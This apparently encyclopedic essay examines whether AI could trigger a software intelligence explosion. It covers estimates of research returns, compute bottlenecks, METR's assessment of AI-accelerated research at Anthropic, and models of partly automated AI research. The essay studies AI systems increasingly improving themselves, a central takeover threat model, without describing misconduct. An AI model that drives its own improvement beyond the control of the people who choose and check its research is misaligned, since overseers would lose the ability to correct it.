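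Some software gains also appeared only because computers grew. A new algorithm may beat an old one on a large machine but offer no advantage on a small one. Epoch AI's estimate that efficiency in computer vision doubled every nine months includes such gains. OpenAI tracked the computing power needed to reach one fixed level of performance and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months. Davidson and Houlden used this difference to cut r from 3 to 1.7, the largest reduction in their table.

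### Research that needs experiments

Even a perfect measurement of past r would not settle what happens when thinking becomes abundant and computing power for experiments stays fixed. Economists often describe research with two inputs by a formula with a constant elasticity of substitution:

F = [γ · K^ρ + (1 − γ) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here F is effective research effort, K is computing power for experiments, L is thinking by people or AI, and γ is the weight on computing power. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, enough extra thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative and L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, so F cannot exceed γ^(1/ρ) · K.

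Suppose that the two inputs have equal weights, both start at 1, and λ is 1. Unlimited thinking then makes research at most about 6 times as fast if ρ is −0.4 (σ = 0.71), and 32 times as fast if ρ is −0.2 (σ = 0.83), so a modest change in σ changes this limit a lot. With ρ at −0.2, a thousand times as much thinking makes research only about 10 times as fast, still well below the limit of 32.

A 32-fold speed-up would fit a year of research into about 11 days, but progress would slow again once effort reached its ceiling, because discoveries keep getting harder. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that when σ is below 1, explosive growth requires discoveries to become easier as software improves. If they did become easier, a constant number of human researchers could also cause an explosion. When σ is above 1, the usual condition that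 r exceed 1 applies. When σ is exactly 1, r(1 − γ) must exceed 1, where 1 − γ is the share of research that depends on thinking.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A company that can easily replace researchers with computing power should buy much more of it per employee when it becomes cheap relative to wages, and these companies did. From 27 observations, Whitfill and Wu estimated a σ of 2.58, which makes researchers and computing power strong substitutes.

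They then assumed that research requires experiments close in size to the largest current models. As those models grew, the price of each experiment rose faster than wages, but the companies did not switch from experiments to researchers. This version gives a σ of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking achieves nothing without more experiments.

We cannot tell from the data which of the two versions is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing power used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments each company could run, which is the input the second version is meant to study. The first version's result also depends heavily on how computing prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different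 method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line. Adding the size of training runs to the first version should not have changed σ much, but it did, which is another reason to doubt that version.

Forethought had already offered several replies to the general objection. One is that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to run experiments as well as AI researchers. If each doubling of software efficiency doubles both the experiments and the thinking that a fixed stock of computers can support, effective effort doubles too, whatever the value of σ, and the condition is again that r exceed 1. But if the compute needed for experiments falls more slowly than the compute needed for thinking, experiments can still hold research back.

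The reply also fails if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest models. Better algorithms would let a company train a more powerful model, but useful tests of the next model would grow just as much, so the company could run no more of them than before. It could avoid this by keeping its models at the same level of ability for a while and using the saved compute to run more copies and more experiments before training smarter models.

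Researchers could also learn more from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed ability to extrapolate does not change the conditions for an explosion. To change them, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating. Eth and Davidson suggest that researchers might also design tests more carefully, stop failing runs early, or turn to methods that need little computing power, such as better prompts and tools.

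The *AI 2027* forecasters asked AI researchers how much they would slow down with a tenth of their computing power. According to Forethought, the researchers estimated about 40 percent. The formula with equal weights and ρ at −0.4 predicts about 75 percent, so the researchers expected computing power to be less of a constraint than this version of the formula implies. However, guesses about a tenfold cut in computing power may be a poor guide to research with thousands of times more thinking.

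### A calculation from OpenAI's growth

Researchers can also estimate r from company budgets, without counting papers. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, OpenAI's computing budget grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. The training efficiency of language models rose about threefold a year. As continuous annual rates, these are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. Computing power accounted for roughly two-thirds of OpenAI's research spending. If that share reflects its contribution to research, total effort grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency (1.1) by that of effort (1.15) gives an r of 0.96.

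That figure describes research in which both inputs grow. If σ is 1 and computing power stays fixed, automation can affect only the third that depends on thinking, and the figure falls to about 0.32, far below the threshold. Davidson and Houlden reduce r by only a quarter for the same reason, and they assume that software, including gains in capability, has recently doubled every three months. That rate is much faster, but using it in the OpenAI calculation still gives only about 0.8.

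This calculation, too, makes strong assumptions, namely that software progress is steady and that share of spending measures importance. The second assumption may not hold when Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips. The calculation also omits university research that OpenAI used. Academic effort probably grew more slowly, so including it would raise r.

Direct experiments could replace some of these assumptions. A company could randomly assign researchers different computing budgets and compare how much each group improves the software. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to estimate σ. Researchers could also test whether algorithms discovered in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, a shortage of computing power matters less.

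Another set of experiments would vary algorithms and training data separately to measure how much past progress came from better data. AI systems might struggle to keep improving the data by thinking alone, although they can already filter it and create new problems to learn from. The largest tests would need as much computing power as training a leading model, so only a few organisations could run them.

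### Hardware and the wider economy

The limits on software alone matter less if AI can also improve the supply of computing power. Suppose automated researchers work on both software and chips, while spending on chips stays constant. The size of this workforce depends on software efficiency multiplied by hardware efficiency, so in the simplest version of the model, progress accelerates if the r for software and the r for hardware add up to more than 1. If the r for software were 0.5, software progress would slow down by itself, but an r above 0.5 for hardware would be enough for acceleration. Forethought cites an estimate of about 5 for AI chips between 2006 and 2022, but warns that it may be too high.

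Better chips also provide more computing power for experiments, which raises the limit on how much research can be done. The wider economy adds another feedback loop, because the extra output from AI can fund more chips and factories. In 2026, Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek modelled these connections as a network in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive. They found that feedback through hardware and the wider economy can produce explosive growth even where software alone would not. According to Chan and colleagues, the model shows that automating software and hardware research fast enough could in principle cause an intelligence explosion, even if some tasks remain hard to automate.

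These wider loops are slower because they require new chips and factories. Growth that depends on hardware could therefore meet the mathematical condition for an explosion and still take years to complete its first few rounds.

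## What AI-assisted research at AI companies shows

The estimates of r described so far come from periods when people did nearly all the research. By 2026, AI systems were doing much of the work at the companies that build them, so researchers could look for the acceleration directly.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Over eleven weeks, METR staff examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast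 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

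Others had already questioned Anthropic's scores. The writer Ramez Naam used Claude to convert the score of Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, to Epoch AI's public scale, and found a less impressive jump. However, the converted score for an older model, Claude 3 Opus, did not match its public score. Another suspicion was that Mythos Preview scored higher simply because it was larger, so progress would slow again once training compute returned to its usual growth. METR's data count against this explanation, since METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

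Benchmarks can also exaggerate how useful a model is. In a study listed in METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs.

METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If Anthropic now makes two years of progress in one, AI supplies 0.8 of the extra year. Without AI, the company would be progressing 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI multiplies its pace by about 1.7. METR calls the 80 percent figure substantially uncertain and thinks other causes probably contributed in late 2025. New methods invented by people can also speed up progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, in three of four capability measures. These models, which work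 through a problem at length before answering, first appeared in 2024, so they were already raising the pace during much of METR's comparison period.

Readers cannot check METR's conclusion. Anthropic had the right to redact anything nonpublic, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which would be especially useful for calculating r.

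Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic said in a public document in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of that document, the company put its central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

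### From lines of code to research progress

Anthropic's figures for individual employees are much larger than a factor of 2. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its codebase as of May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent guessed that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI.

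Anthropic says that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and it expects the survey answers were somewhat too high. METR (2026) had found an earlier Anthropic survey weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. People are also poor judges of their own speed. In a METR experiment in early 2025, software developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had slowed them by about 20 percent.

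Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues do not all agree with the analysis, worked out what eight times as much code would mean for research. Coding is only part of a researcher's job. If AI speeds up nothing else, a standard economic formula gives

U = M^c

where U is the increase in a researcher's total output, M is the increase in code and c is the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. With M at 8 and c at one half, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

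This formula assumes that coding and other work can replace each other to a moderate degree, but U hardly changes without that assumption. If they replace each other poorly, researchers spend less time on coding once it becomes fast and more on other work. AI must then have made coding about 23 times as fast for total code to rise eightfold, and U is 2.75. If they replace each other easily, researchers spend more time on coding, so a speed-up of less than fivefold is enough to explain the extra code, and U is 2.91.

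The quality of the code matters more. If AI mainly speeds up unimportant code, U falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI also uses nearly twice as many lines to do the same job, as in Kwa's rough central estimate from the 2025 experiment, U is about 2. Researchers may also write programs just because it has become easy or fun. Kwa's final estimate of U is about 2.5.

A company's progress depends on computing power as well as its researchers, so the overall speed-up is smaller still. Kwa uses a suggestion by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that progress rises with researcher output to the power 0.55, which means researchers would have to produce 3.5 times as much to double the overall pace. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that they would have to produce about 5 times as much, while Anthropic's own statements imply about 40 times. If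 the exponent is constant in each case, Kwa's figure of a 2.5-fold increase in researcher output makes overall progress 1.7, 1.5 or 1.2 times as fast, respectively. The 1.7 matches the contribution of AI that METR's figures imply, although METR studied a slightly later period.

The gains are also uneven. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the code run three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run 52 times as fast eleven months later. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast. But this test has a fixed goal and an automatic score.

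Anthropic also tested its models' judgement, using real research sessions in which an employee had taken an unhelpful detour. Another Claude model, which could see how each session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggested next step better than the employee's in 64 percent of cases. When the employee's choice was good, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20 percent of the time. Claude now writes code so quickly that human review has become a bottleneck.

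### Why a speed-up does not reveal r

Even if AI has doubled the pace of research, r could still be above or below 1. The size of an immediate speed-up depends on λ and on how much research effort AI adds, but not on β, whose effect appears only as progress continues.

For example, suppose efficiency doubles every 12 months before automation and λ is 0.5. Quadrupling research effort then immediately shortens the doubling time to 6 months, whatever the value of β. If AI now does all the research on fixed hardware, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^(λ−β) each time efficiency doubles.

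| β | r | Change in growth rate with each doubling | Successive doublings (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | falls 29% | 7.2, 10.1, 14.3, 20.3 … |
| 0.25 | 2 | rises 19% | 5.5, 4.6, 3.9, 3.3 … |

If β is 1, the whole speed-up is gone after two doublings, whereas if β is 0.25, progress keeps accelerating. The two cases are hard to tell apart in the first year. Average progress over that year is about 1.5 times the old pace if β is 1 and 2.5 times if β is 0.25, and both figures lie within METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

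Real companies do not hold their hardware fixed either. Kwa says that computing power is tripling every year. In the simple model, this triples the automated workforce, which makes research 73 percent faster if λ is 0.5. If efficiency doubles in the same year and β is 1, its growth rate rises by 22 percent, whereas with fixed hardware it would have fallen by 29 percent. METR found that training compute did not start growing faster, but even steady growth is enough to hide the slowdown. Hiring more researchers has the same effect.

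METR measured points on a capability index, while r concerns efficiency. Twice as many points per year means twice the growth rate of efficiency only if each point always represents the same proportional gain in efficiency. Anthropic's models also increasingly score close to the maximum on its benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

### A threshold for partly automated research

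The simple model assumes that AI does all the research, which is not yet true anywhere. Tadepalli derives a condition that applies while people still do part of it. AI research consists of many different tasks, some of which only people can do. As AI technology advances, AI takes over more of the tasks, which Tadepalli calls capability. It also does more work per unit of computing power on the tasks it has already taken over, which he calls efficiency. Each has its own rate of return:

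Efficiency returns: r_E = λη / β

Capability returns: r_C = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

In this model, a 1 percent advance in AI technology raises efficiency by η percent and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ percent. The elasticity σ, assumed to be below 1, now measures how easily output on one research task can make up for too little on another. A software intelligence explosion requires both returns to exceed 1.

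If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit how productive research can become. With σ at 0.61, unlimited AI labour makes research at most about six times as productive when AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times when it can do 90 percent. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of computers has to spread the same amount of labour over more tasks. But an explosion can happen without AI ever taking over every task, as long as the human share shrinks fast enough.

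Both returns can be calculated from growth rates. Efficiency returns are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research labour. Tadepalli puts the two continuous annual rates at 0.92 and 0.86, which gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

Capability is harder to measure. Anthropic has sorted its research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each, but published only totals. Tadepalli therefore uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with 50 percent success. Since 2023 the time horizon has doubled about every 131 days. Judging by the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's test suite, each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work still left to people. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of the growth in time horizons to better software and the rest to more computing power. The result is a capability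 return of 3.45.

Both estimates are very uncertain. Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times:

| | Central estimate | 95 percent interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both above 1 | | | 49% |

Tadepalli stresses that the 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion. It depends on the ranges he chose, which come from past data. The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is firmer, since efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80 percent of draws. But the four estimates of efficiency growth that he combined differ widely. The highest, based on the falling price of running models, would give efficiency returns of 1.36, while the lowest, which excludes gains that depend on larger computers, would give 0.10.

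The model also leaves out the computing power needed to train new models and run experiments. Tadepalli's calculation likewise measures research input by the number of staff, although computing budgets were growing faster. The earlier calculation from OpenAI's growth counted both staff and computing, and put the growth of total effort at 1.15 a year. Replacing 0.86 with 1.15 lowers efficiency returns to 0.8 and capability returns to about 2.6, so the central estimate no longer implies an explosion.

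Time horizons may overstate AI capability. The model assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon, but some short tasks are among the hardest to automate. A senior researcher might need only a few minutes to decide which of ten experiments to run, and Anthropic's tests suggest that AI is weakest at this kind of judgement. The model may also understate the effect of an AI with better judgement than any person, because it treats choosing much better research directions as doing an existing task more efficiently.

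### People and AI improving AI together

AI progress at Anthropic has sped up without stalling or exploding. This does not refute Yudkowsky's "bottleneck or breakthrough" prediction, which was about an AI working alone. At Anthropic, people choose the research problems and decide which results to trust, and the company keeps adding computing power. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers saw early signs that it might soon. If Anthropic's staff stopped work, progress on its models might well stall, as Yudkowsky's prediction allows.

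In an experiment that came closer to unaided research, Anthropic had Claude agents work on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23 percent of the gap between poor and ideal supervision. The agents designed their own experiments and closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing power. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The agents were also not improving themselves, so the experiment did not test whether one gain would lead to the next.

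Joint progress by people and AI counts against the idea that AI must either do very little for its own development or take it over suddenly. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. The period of joint work could therefore bring large gains before any AI can improve itself alone. In Tadepalli's model, an intelligence explosion can even begin during this period, because people always keep some of the tasks.

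In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky set the test of whether progress would stay smooth past the level of a very smart human. That test has only partly begun, because Claude has surpassed skilled people at some parts of research but not at choosing what to work on.
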